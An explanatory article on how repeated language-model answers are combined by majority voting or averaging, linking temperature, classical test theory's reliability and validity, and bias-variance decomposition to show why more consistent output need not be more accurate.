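# Consistency and accuracy when language-model answers are combined: why reducing variance need not improve correctness

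## How one model gives many answers, and how they are combined

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these programs, and someone who asks one the same question twice may get two different answers. The wording will usually differ, and on a hard arithmetic problem the numbers might too. Developers often respond by asking the question many times and combining the results, usually by returning the most common answer. The combined answer varies less from one occasion to the next than a single answer does. Whether it is also correct more often depends on which answer the model gives most often.

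### Sampling and temperature

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To continue a text, it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands, and turns the scores into probabilities. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature, which the user or the provider sets. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token.

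*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support system choosing its next step in a refund dispute. The four options have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, and the temperature sets how much the gaps between the scores affect the choice.

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0.1% |
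| 1.0 | 64% | 20% | 14% | 2% |
| 2.0 | 45% | 25% | 21% | 8% |

At temperature 1, the system looks up the order in about 64 runs out of 100 and does something else in the other 36. Halving the temperature cuts those 36 runs to 13, and doubling it raises them to 55. The ranking of the options stays the same at all three temperatures. NYU's *Effect of Temperature*, a guide for programmers, shows the same effect in ordinary prose. When asked to complete "The sun is shining and the sky is", a model at a low temperature will nearly always write "blue", while at 2.0 it might write "a really peculiar shade of chartreuse today".

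Each drawn token becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the next scores, so a different word early in a worked solution can lead to a different method and a different final answer.

### Temperature zero

As the temperature falls towards zero, nearly all the probability moves to the highest-scoring token. A temperature of exactly zero would mean dividing by zero, so software that offers this setting skips random sampling and takes the highest-scoring token each time, which is called greedy decoding. This removes most of the variation without combining answers, and it requires generating only one answer instead of many.

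Outputs can still vary when the same prompt is repeated exactly at temperature 0. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of such runs and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced new text. Those figures count any change of wording, but *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) reports that accuracy on college mathematics questions also varied across twenty identical runs at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, quotes an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab that providers process many users' requests together in batches, whose size changes with the load on the server. This slightly alters the arithmetic, which is enough to change which token is chosen when two are nearly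 tied.

Users of some recent models cannot set the temperature to zero. An error message posted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows GPT-5 mini rejecting every value except 1. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, lists the temperature setting as removed for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Users who want steadier answers from these models need another method, and the obvious one is to combine several samples.

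### From tokens to answers

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), the best-known paper on voting, includes a worked example from PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time. Henry rides 60 miles and stops twice, after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. Greedy decoding produced 60 − 20 = 40, without subtracting the last 15 miles. Two sampled solutions reached 25, one by subtracting both distances from 60 and the other by placing the later stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20.

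The two sampled solutions differ as texts and agree as answers, and voting looks only at the answers. The *answer distribution* is the set of probabilities with which a model, given one fixed question and prompt, returns each possible final answer. The probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ adds up every reasoning path $r$ that ends in it:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r, a \mid q)$$

This sum has too many terms to compute directly. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ possible continuations of twenty tokens. But each sampled solution is one draw from the answer distribution, so the distribution can be estimated by sampling many solutions and counting how often each final answer appears.

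The *modal answer* is the most probable answer in the distribution. *Majority voting* means sampling several answers and returning the most frequent one, and *agreement* is the share of samples that match it. Suppose that in ten samples of the Henry problem, the answer 25 appears four times, 40 appears three times, and three other numbers appear once each. The vote returns 25, with agreement of 40%. (This is strictly a plurality, since no answer has more than half the samples, but "majority" is the usual term in the literature.) *Accuracy* is the probability of a correct final answer, or the observed share of correct answers over a set of questions. Unlike agreement, it can only be measured with an answer key.

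The modal answer need not be the greedy answer, because greedy decoding follows the likeliest token at each step and doesn't add up the probabilities of different paths to the same answer. In an invented example, one way of opening the Henry solution has probability 0.4 and leads to 40, while two other openings have probability 0.3 each and lead to 25. Greedy decoding returns 40 every time, but the modal answer is 25, with probability 0.6. If the user lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.25, the probability of the opening that leads to 40 rises to 0.61, and 40 becomes the modal answer. The answer distribution therefore depends on the model's settings as well as the model, and changing the temperature can change which answer wins a vote.

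Voting can also replace a correct greedy answer with a wrong one. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that this happened on 3 to 10.5% of prompts in tests of two small models on mathematics problems.

### The original case for voting

When Wang and colleagues first posted their paper in 2022, researchers had recently found that models solve more problems if the prompt leads them to write out their reasoning, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The usual practice was to decode that reasoning greedily. Wang and colleagues proposed to sample many reasoning paths instead, discard the reasoning, and return the most frequent final answer. Written as a formula for $m$ samples with answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the procedure returns

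$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the sample gave the answer $a$ and 0 if it did not.

Wang and colleagues argued that a problem which takes some thought usually has several routes to its one correct answer, as the Henry problem does. A model can also go wrong in several ways, but there is no reason for different mistakes to lead to the same number, so the most frequent answer should tend to be the correct one. They offered this as a hypothesis and then tested it on four models.

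On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, PaLM-540B answered 56.5% correctly with greedy decoding and 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples (the voting figure is an average over ten repetitions). Voting required no extra training and no labelled examples beyond the few in the prompt. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the whole solution, adjusted for length. This gave 74.1%, no better than a plain count, because the model assigned similar probabilities to most of its solutions.

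The comparison is with greedy decoding, which is often more accurate than one random sample. For the smaller model UL2-20B on a set of algebra questions called AQuA, one sample was right 19.7% of the time, greedy decoding 23.6%, and a vote over 40 samples 26.9%. Turning the temperature down to get the greedy answer therefore gave roughly half of the vote's improvement over a single sample.

Scattering may not explain all of the benefit. Wrong answers to a numerical problem can differ from one another, but all wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same. PaLM-540B's accuracy still rose from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, because the correct answer was the more common of the two on about 82% of them.

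Voting improves accuracy less with newer models on tests like these. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on the mathematics test MATH-500 with one answer and 99.6% with fifteen. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points on the general-knowledge test HotpotQA. The study was small, and it used a second model to pick the most consistent answer, whereas Wang and colleagues counted how often each answer appeared. On harder tests, voting can change the score more, in either direction. Even so, *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) notes that people usually treat voting as a safe way to raise accuracy.

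Wang and colleagues called their method "self-consistency", which causes some confusion because the name also sounds like a property of a model. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) studies whether a model has such a property, by testing if it gives the same answer when it gets the same multiple-choice question again. Voting does not require this property, since a vote can return an answer even when the model's answers vary a lot. Neither sense of the word implies that an answer is correct. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026), which describes a way to find a model's most consistent answer with less computation, notes that this answer "need not be the correct answer". "Majority voting" is the clearer name for the method, and "consistency" for the property.

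### Other ways of combining outputs

Voting over samples from one model is the simplest scheme to run, since it only requires calling the model repeatedly, but the computation grows in proportion to the number of samples. *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, therefore allocates more samples to difficult questions and fewer to easy ones.

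When the output is a number or a probability, averaging takes the place of voting. Forecasting is the main example. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that averaging ten GPT-5.1 forecasts lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The kind of average seems to matter little. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an automated forecasting system, found that the mean, the median and a mean that leaves out the extremes all did much better than one forecast picked at random.

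Votes can also combine answers from different models. This may help if models from different developers make different mistakes, but weaker models can also outvote a stronger one. On medical questions, *From Small to Large* (2026) found that a vote of twelve models scored 88.0% and the best single model 88.3%. With five models per vote, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy of 65.5% for the average member, 78.1% for the vote and 84.7% for the best member. Voting was therefore better than picking a model at random, but worse than using the best model, which the user would have to identify in advance. The vote's accuracy fell to 72.4% when an answer needed more than half the votes and questions without such an answer counted as missed.

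Panels of model judges apply the same idea to grading. Developers often use one language model to assess the output of another, and *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed replacing the single judge with a panel of diverse models, whose verdicts are combined by voting or averaging. A panel adds more when its members make different errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

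### Two questions with the same accuracy

To illustrate the effect of voting, the table gives a model's answer distribution on two imaginary questions, A and B, each with four options.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question A | 0.35 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.15 |
| Question B | 0.35 | 0.45, 0.10, 0.10 |

A single sampled answer is right 35% of the time on both questions, so recording only whether each answer is right or wrong would not reveal a difference between them, however many answers are sampled.

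Majority voting makes the output steadier on both questions, but more often correct only on A. The correct answer to A is the most common one (the mode), though its share is well below half, so a vote over enough independent samples returns it almost every time. The most common answer to B is the wrong one, with a share of 0.45, so a vote over enough samples almost never returns the correct answer. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) accordingly calls this kind of voting a "mode amplifier".

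The total probability of a mistake is 0.65 in both cases. On A the mistakes are spread across different wrong answers, as Wang and colleagues expected, but on B most of them are the same wrong answer.

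## Reliability and validity: being consistent and being right

A large vote on question B consistently gives the wrong answer. Psychologists met the same problem in testing people, because a test can give consistent scores that have little to do with what its makers wanted to measure. Scores also vary, and someone who takes a test twice rarely gets exactly the same score. In the theory of testing, *reliability* is how consistent the results are, and *validity* is how well they measure what the tester wants to measure. The theory includes a formula for how much pooling several measurements improves reliability, and another for how far validity can improve as a result.

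### True scores and criteria

Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, dates the theory to the early twentieth century and to Charles Spearman, who showed in 1904 how to correct a correlation for errors of measurement. The theory treats an observed score $X$ as the sum of a true score $T$ and a random error $E$:

$$X = T + E$$

A person's true score is the average they would get over endless repetitions of the test, so the errors average to zero by definition. The Personality Project, a website on personality research, gives the example of students who flip a coin before reporting their age, adding a year for heads and subtracting a year for tails. Every report is wrong, but the average of ten reports from one student will be close to the real age.

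The name "true score" is misleading, though. Suppose the students also add three years to every report because they want to seem older. The average then settles on the real age plus three, which is the true score. Any error that pushes all the measurements the same way becomes part of $T$. A wrong answer key does this too, since marking the test again with the same key gives the same wrong marks.

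Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in true scores:

$$\rho_{XX'} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2}$$

Two equivalent versions of a test measure the same true score with independent errors, so the correlation between their scores equals the test's reliability. If the reliability is 0.5, half the variance in scores comes from stable differences between people and half from chance.

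Validity depends on how people use the scores. The 2014 edition of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing, a set of American professional guidelines, defines it as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular purpose. The textbook chapter *Validity* adds that the same scores can therefore be more valid for one purpose than for another.

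*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes four ways to investigate validity. Two compare the test with an outside criterion, such as later job performance or another measure taken at the same time. A third checks whether the questions are a fair sample of the subject. The fourth, construct validation, is for qualities such as anxiety that have no fully adequate criterion. Researchers check whether the scores relate to many other observations as a theory of anxiety predicts. Validity is easier to investigate when questions have known answers, because the answer key is the criterion. Accuracy then measures validity directly, provided the key is right.

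Cronbach and Meehl also warned that "high internal consistency may lower validity". Internal consistency is the agreement between the parts of one test. An arithmetic test made of twenty nearly identical multiplications would be very consistent but would miss most of arithmetic. Habits of answering can also lower validity. Cronbach and Meehl mention a reasoning test whose scores depended strongly on people's tendency to choose "probably true" over "certainly true", whatever the question was about.

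### What pooling can improve

Suppose a tester averages $k$ equivalent measurements of the same person. The true score stays the same, and the variance of the error falls to $\sigma_E^2/k$. Putting this into the definition of reliability gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the reliability of one measurement. OnlineStatBook, a statistics textbook, applies it to a 50-question test with a reliability of 0.70. Adding 25 questions makes the test 1.5 times as long and raises its reliability to 0.78. The formula assumes that the new questions resemble the old ones, and adding poor questions can even lower reliability.

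The correlation between a test and a criterion $Y$ is the test's validity coefficient. Random errors have no connection with the criterion, so they contribute nothing to this correlation and only dilute it:

$$\rho_{XY} = \rho_{TY}\sqrt{\rho_{XX'}}$$

The correlation $\rho_{TY}$ between the true score and the criterion cannot be more than 1, so a validity coefficient cannot exceed the square root of the reliability, a limit called the attenuation bound. Dividing the observed correlation by that square root gives $\rho_{TY}$, the correlation that perfectly reliable scores would have with the criterion. If the criterion also contains random error, the divisor is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In an example from *Standard Formulation*, an online guide, two measures that each have a reliability of 0.8 and correlate at 0.4 have a corrected correlation of 0.5.

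The table shows what pooling does to a measurement with a reliability of 0.5 and a validity of 0.30.

| Measurements pooled | Reliability | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.42 |

Pooling eight measurements removes most of the random error and raises validity by a third. Pooling more adds little, because the true score has a correlation of only 0.42 with the criterion. Raising validity above 0.42 would take a different kind of measurement.

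Pooling strengthens a misleading relationship in the same way. If one measurement correlates at −0.30 with the criterion, the average of eight correlates at −0.40. Something similar happens with categorical answers in Question B, where pooling makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

### Kinds of consistency in a language model

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes reliability and validity as two ends of one scale. Reliability is agreement between two measurements of the same thing by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between measurements by methods as different as possible. One of the paper's examples is a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive. The ratings had reliabilities of 0.74 to 0.89, but scores on a word-association test of the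 same four traits correlated at most 0.16 with the ratings of the matching trait. The word-association test was itself unreliable (0.28 to 0.42), but all four correlations would still be below 0.3 after correcting for attenuation.

When someone describes a language model as consistent, they may be making any of several comparisons.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
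| Across samples | Model and prompt | The random draws |
| Across paraphrases | Model and question | The wording |
| Between answer and evaluation | Model and concept | The task: producing something, then judging it |
| Across models | Question and prompt | The model |

Repeated samples from one model are more similar measurements than answers from different models, so agreement among them is closer to pure reliability. Agreement between models is closer to validity, to the extent that the models differ.

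A model can do well on one comparison and badly on another. Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, tested Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini on an eye chart for people who cannot read Roman letters. The chart shows a capital E turned in different directions, and the patient says which way each one points. Operators uploaded six such charts, each with 61 letters, to the ordinary chat applications, using two versions of the instructions and both a fast mode and a slower "thinking" mode. On four charts, all the letters pointed the same way, and the researchers counted a reply as consistent if it gave a single direction for the whole chart, right or wrong.

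Grok's fast mode was consistent in this sense in 98% of replies. But its most common direction for a chart was the same under both versions of the instructions only 42% of the time, and two operators using the same instructions got the same direction only half the time. In fast mode, each of the four models was consistent in at least 96% of replies, but all four gave the same direction for only 32% of the letters.

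Gemini's fast mode was consistent in 96% of replies and read 43.0% of the letters correctly. That 43.0% includes two charts with mixed directions, on which Gemini scored 68%. On the four uniform charts, it read at least 88% of the right-facing letters correctly, but only 11% of those facing left, 1.4% of those facing down and none of those facing up. Its average on these four charts was at most 28%, close to the 25% it would have scored by always answering "right".

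The 61 labels in a reply depend on one another, since a model that has already written "right" thirty times will probably write it again. A high score therefore does not show that the model would repeat the error in a new conversation. The operators also did not always record which version of a model they used.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, separated the effect of wording from that of random sampling by turning sampling off and giving 13 models several paraphrases of each factual or mathematical question. Automatic checks removed paraphrases that changed the meaning, and human annotators who looked at about 1,250 pairs agreed with 92–98% of the checks' results. Some models' marks still varied with the wording on up to 47% of questions.

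Overall accuracy can hide these changes. Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model, scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, both with the original wording and with a vote across the wordings. But its mark (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed between the two methods on 23% of the questions.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, compared what a model produces with how it later judges the result. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the new question. In another, it gives an example of something and lists the example's attributes, then checks whether the example has them. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line on a soccer field and then rejected its own description.

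Random variation does not fully explain these contradictions. When Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 200 of the tests five times each, on average 92% of the runs matched the most common result for that test, and the figure was only slightly lower where that result was a contradiction. A model can therefore give consistent results across samples even if its answers within a test regularly contradict each other.

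### Is reliability necessary for validity?

Wasif and colleagues conclude that reliability is "necessary but not sufficient" for validity on their task. The attenuation bound supports the claim that it is necessary, since a test with zero reliability must have zero validity. But the bound concerns correlations between scores, so applying it to a model's answers takes some care.

A model that answers B to every multiple-choice question gives the same answers across samples and paraphrases, but its accuracy is only 25% if the correct answers are spread evenly over four options. Its reliability in the classical sense is undefined, because reliability is a share of the variance and these answers have no variance. Repeating the same answer is therefore not enough to make a measurement reliable in this sense, because the output also has to change when the thing measured changes.

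Some real models may behave like this. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six standard tests, each in its original wording and in five paraphrases. On average, a model gave the same answer to all six versions of 70–85% of the questions. Among models with 16 to 150 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training), the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, so the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate.

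Lunardi and colleagues suggest that small models may repeat an answer because they understand little of the question. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that six of the models always chose the same option. Four of the weakest models, from three different developers, have the same accuracy as one another on each of the six tests, to the nearest percentage point (22%, 25%, 23%, 27%, 22% and 25%). Two others differ from them by one point on one test. Models that always chose the same option would be perfectly consistent but only about 24% accurate, which would pull the correlation down. The negative correlation therefore does not show that making a small model more consistent would make it less accurate.

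If the software removes all randomness, a model at temperature zero also gives the same answer each time, whether its accuracy is 5% or 95%. Its reliability across repetitions is then 1, so the attenuation bound allows any validity. The repetition results from the setting, so it is not evidence that the answer is correct.

Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, tested five small models at temperature zero on 200 questions from each of three medical question sets. Every question appeared in five styles, including a formal one, a plain one and one that asked the model to answer as a physician. The consistency score was the share of the five answers that matched the most common one. Google's Gemma 2 was the most consistent model on all three sets, averaging 0.85 to 0.89. It was also the least accurate of the four models trained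 to follow instructions, at 33% to 43.5%. Meta's Llama 3.2 was less consistent (0.77 to 0.81) but more accurate (49% to 65%).

One of the sets, MedQA, comes from US medical licensing examinations. Gemma 2 gave the same answer in all five styles to 127 of the 200 MedQA questions, and 77 of those answers were wrong. One question describes a woman with recurrent chest pain that wakes her at night. The correct treatment was a nitrate, but Gemma 2 chose propranolol, a beta-blocker, all five times.

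Hariprasad's figures imply that Gemma 2 was right on 39% of the MedQA questions where all five answers matched and on 41% of the others, so its consistency did not indicate which answers were correct. Hariprasad limited every reply to ten tokens, which left no room for reasoning. The study also tested no model with more than 7 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

A model can also have the opposite pattern, where single answers vary but the modal answer is always right. Suppose that on every question the correct answer has a probability of 0.4 and six wrong answers have a probability of 0.1 each. Two independent samples agree only 22% of the time ($0.4^2 + 6 \times 0.1^2$), and a single sample is right 40% of the time, but a vote over 40 samples is right about 99% of the time. The vote is also very reliable, since two separate votes over 40 samples would agree about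 98% of the time. Reliability is therefore still necessary for validity here, as long as both terms describe the same output, either a single answer or the result of a vote.

For answers that are either right or wrong, there is a simple counterpart to the attenuation bound. Two samples that are both correct must agree, so the chance that they agree is at least the chance that both are correct. If the samples are independent, with accuracy $a$ and a chance $s$ of agreeing, then

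$$s \ge a^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a \le \sqrt{s}$$

The same bound holds for averages over a set of questions, because the average of the squares is at least the square of the average. If two samples agree 22% of the time, single answers can be right at most 47% of the time, so low consistency across samples rules out high accuracy for single answers. High consistency rules out very little, since accuracy could be anything from 0 to 98% when two samples agree 96% of the time.

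### What consistency is worth on its own

Consistency has some value even when it does not improve accuracy. If two people in identical circumstances apply for a benefit and a model recommends approving only one, nobody can give the other a good reason for the difference. People describe the same circumstances in different words, so treating like cases alike requires more than giving the same answer to the same prompt. Faghih and colleagues argue that many high-stakes uses need a model to respond in the same way when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning.

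Steady output is also easier to investigate. Someone who wants to know why a model recommended rejecting an application can rerun the case, changing one detail at a time, and see what alters the result. If the output varies by chance, they have to run each version many times to see a detail's effect. Developers have the same difficulty when they check whether an update has changed a model's behavior.

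People can sometimes correct a predictable error. If a bathroom scale always reads two kilograms too high, its owner can subtract two. Such a correction works only if different inputs still give different outputs. In the eye-chart study, Claude's fast mode read every letter correctly when the letters faced down. When they faced up, it still mostly answered "down" and got none right. Even a user who knew about the problem could not tell from the answer "down" which way the letters pointed. When researchers sent the same charts through Claude's programming interface with the full instructions, Claude read the upward-facing letters correctly. Anyone relying on a known pattern of errors therefore has to test the product they will actually use.

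Consistency is also useful when a model checks its own work. A coding agent, for example, may write a change to a program and then review it. If it applies one standard when writing and another when reviewing, its objections are hard to interpret. Mancoridis and Hitzig point out that developers might therefore choose the more self-consistent of two models with similar test scores. They then examined whether more self-consistent models make fewer mistakes.

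They used realistic medical cases in which physicians had confirmed errors by language models, and measured how often each of ten models repeated those errors. They matched the errors to medical concepts such as triage, which gave 440 model-concept pairs. After adjusting for accuracy on ordinary medical questions, they found that the more self-consistent models repeated *more* of the errors. In their statistical model, going from chance-level to perfect self-consistency roughly triples the odds of repeating an error (coefficient 1.116, p = 0.036).

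This result comes from differences between only ten models. Within a single model, greater self-consistency on a concept did not predict more errors on that concept (coefficient 0.147, p = 0.66). The association also became much weaker when the researchers left out one test, in which a model writes an answer with incomplete reasoning and then endorses it. That behavior closely resembles some of the medical errors, such as advice that omits a safety warning. A general tendency to answer "yes" could also make a model look self-consistent, and Mancoridis and Hitzig say more work is needed to separate the two. Their result is a reason to test accuracy separately from consistency, but it does not show that making a model more consistent causes mistakes.

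### One error for everyone

When many people rely on the same model, its consistency also affects how errors are spread among them. Suppose 1,000 clinics ask the same question about a drug, and two models each have a 60% chance of being right. The expected number of wrong answers is 400 for both models. The first draws a new answer for each clinic, so the number of wrong answers is between 370 and 430 about 95% of the time. The second gives every clinic the same answer, so the number is either 0 or 1,000.

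If each wrong answer does the same harm, independently of the others, the expected harm is also the same. But if the errors strain something the clinics share, such as the supply of a drug, 1,000 errors at once could do far more damage than 400. On the other hand, a single error repeated everywhere may be easier to repair once someone finds it, because the same correction works for everyone.

The second model's error is harder to detect. If the question has two possible answers, two clinics that compare answers from the first model will disagree 48% of the time, and each disagreement shows that one of them is wrong. Clinics using the second model will never disagree. Repetition might also make people more confident in the error. Hariprasad imagines a physician who keeps getting the answer "pulmonary embolism" however they phrase the question, and takes this as a sign of confidence when the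 patient really has pneumonia. The study did not test whether physicians react this way.

Majority voting makes a system more like the second model. If users ask questions A and B equally often, a vote over many answers raises overall accuracy from 35% to about 50%, but nearly everyone who asks question B now gets the wrong answer.

### When steadier output is worth some accuracy

A steadier but less accurate output can be better for ranking. Suppose two essays deserve marks of 70 and 64. One grader always gives five marks too few, so the essays get 65 and 59. Another grader makes random errors that average to zero, with a standard deviation of five marks. The second grader typically misses the correct mark by about four marks, compared with five for the first, but it puts the essays in the wrong order about 20% of the time. The first grader always orders them correctly.

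The first grader is therefore better for choosing the winner of a competition. The second is better for deciding who passes if the pass mark is 60, because the first always fails the essay that deserves 64, while the second fails it about 21% of the time. The same scores can be valid for one use and not for another.

Giving up some accuracy for consistency can also be reasonable if the errors are minor and easy to reverse, and someone is checking for them. If a model that sorts a company's mail always sends one type of letter to the wrong department, the staff can add a rule that redirects it. Slightly fewer errors would be harder to handle if they could affect any letter. In decisions about people, a small loss of accuracy may be acceptable for the sake of equal treatment if those affected can appeal and a successful appeal corrects the decision for everyone in the same position.

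The case for steadier output is much weaker when errors are serious and hard to notice, or always affect the same people. Choosing Gemma 2 over Llama 3.2 for its consistency would lower accuracy by 9 percentage points on MedQA, a difference that could be due to chance, and by 32 points on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. Hariprasad favors Llama 3.2 for clinics where there may be little human oversight.

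A model's answers are sometimes both consistent and correct. In the eye-chart study, GPT's fast mode gave a single direction in every reply about a uniform chart, and it read 97% of all the letters correctly.

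## Bias and variance under two ways of scoring

Averaging numerical answers cannot raise the expected squared error, however poor the individual answers are, but voting on multiple-choice answers can raise the chance of a wrong answer. The effects differ because a numerical answer is scored by its distance from the truth, while a multiple-choice answer is scored only as right or wrong. Both results can be derived by splitting the error into *bias*, the error of the central answer, and *variance*, the spread of individual answers around it.

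### Squared error

Suppose a model estimates a quantity whose true value is $\theta$, and its answer $X$ varies from sample to sample around a mean $\mu$. The usual penalty is the squared error, $(X-\theta)^2$. Adding and subtracting $\mu$ inside the bracket and multiplying out gives three terms:

$$E[(X-\theta)^2] = E[(X-\mu)^2] + 2(\mu-\theta)\,E[X-\mu] + (\mu-\theta)^2$$

The middle term is zero, because deviations from a mean average to zero. The first term is the variance, $\sigma^2$, and the last is the square of the bias. (The square puts the bias in the same units as the variance, as the textbook chapter *Bias, variance, and estimators* points out.)

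As with pooled test scores, averaging $n$ independent answers keeps the mean and divides the variance by $n$. The expected squared error of the average, $\bar{X}_n$, is therefore

$$E[(\bar{X}_n-\theta)^2] = (\mu-\theta)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The expected squared error is largest when $n$ is 1, so in expectation averaging never does worse than a single draw, and it does better whenever the answers vary. A single draw can still beat a particular average. Averaging more samples cannot bring the expected squared error below the squared bias.

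In *Bagging Predictors*, Breiman (1996) proved the same inequality for predictors trained on different data. Bagging trains many predictors on random resamples of one data set, then averages numerical outputs or takes a vote on categorical ones. The more the predictors vary, the more averaging can help. On five data sets with numerical outcomes, averaging 25 decision trees lowered the squared error by 21% to 46%.

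### The case for always reducing noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, base a general argument about human judgment on this formula. They call the standard deviation of the judgments noise, so the variance is noise squared. In their main example, a retailer's forecasters predict its market share in one region. The forecasts average 44%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the true share is 34%. Bias and noise are both 10, so the mean squared error is 100 + 100 = 200. Halving either bias or noise lowers the error to 125.

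Halving the noise lowers the mean squared error, even though the share of forecasts that are too high rises from 84% to 98%. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein accept that the forecasts look "more precisely wrong", but very large errors have become rarer, and squaring gives those errors the most weight. For example, reducing an error from 11 centimeters to 10 lowers the squared error by 21, compared with 1 for reducing an error from 1 centimeter to 0.

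They conclude, "Whenever you observe noise, you should work to reduce it!" An organization can start before it knows the right answers, by giving several people the same case and seeing how much their answers differ. Sampling a language model repeatedly on the same question likewise measures its variance without an answer key. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Nesterak reports that Kahneman suspects noise often causes more error than bias does.

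The book's claim that reducing noise always helps as much as reducing bias by the same amount is true only if the two start out equal or the amounts are measured in squared units. With a bias of 20 and noise of 10, cutting the bias by 5 lowers the squared error by 175, while cutting the noise by 5 lowers it by 75. Still, the benefit of a given cut in noise doesn't depend on the bias, so reducing noise is worthwhile.

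The reduction in variance must also leave the bias unchanged. Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, quotes a warning from the book that some methods of reducing noise might "produce systematic bias". Averaging independent answers avoids this problem because it doesn't change the mean.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein also say that their conclusions depend on using mean squared error. They give the example of catching a train, where arriving five minutes late is no worse than arriving one minute late. In their view, such consequences belong to a later stage of the decision, after someone has made a purely factual estimate, and squared error is appropriate for the estimate itself.

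But a purely factual estimate can also have an all-or-nothing score. Suppose the retailer counts a forecast as correct only if it is within 5 points of the true share. If the forecasts follow a bell curve, a single forecast has a 24% chance of being correct, the average of four has a 16% chance, and the average of sixteen has a 2% chance. Meanwhile, the mean squared error falls from 200 to 125 to 106.

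Averaging is safe under absolute error as well as squared error. The absolute error of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute errors, and the same is true of any convex penalty, meaning one where each further unit of error adds at least as much penalty as the last. An all-or-nothing score isn't convex. Once an answer is wrong, making it more wrong adds no penalty, so turning large errors into smaller ones doesn't improve the score.

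### Right-or-wrong scoring

Categorical answers such as "propranolol" and "nitrate" have no mean, so they need a different central answer. In *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2000), Domingos defines the central answer for any score as the one with the smallest average loss when compared with all the answers. Under squared error this is the mean, under absolute error the median, and under right-or-wrong scoring the mode. Bias is the loss of the central answer compared with the correct one, and variance is the average loss of individual answers compared with the central one.

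Domingos studied programs trained on different data sets, but the same algebra applies to repeated samples from one language model. We assume that the answer key is right, so we omit the full version's term for cases where the correct answer varies. The bias $B$ is 0 if the modal answer is correct and 1 if it is wrong. The variance $V$ is the probability that a sample differs from the modal answer.

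If the modal answer is correct, a sample is wrong exactly when it differs from the mode, so the error rate is $V$. If the modal answer is wrong and there are only two options, a sample is *right* exactly when it differs from the mode, so the error rate is $1-V$. One formula covers both cases:

$$P(\text{wrong}) = B + (1-2B)V$$

Variance therefore adds to the error where the mode is right and subtracts from it where the mode is wrong. Under squared error, variance always adds to the error.

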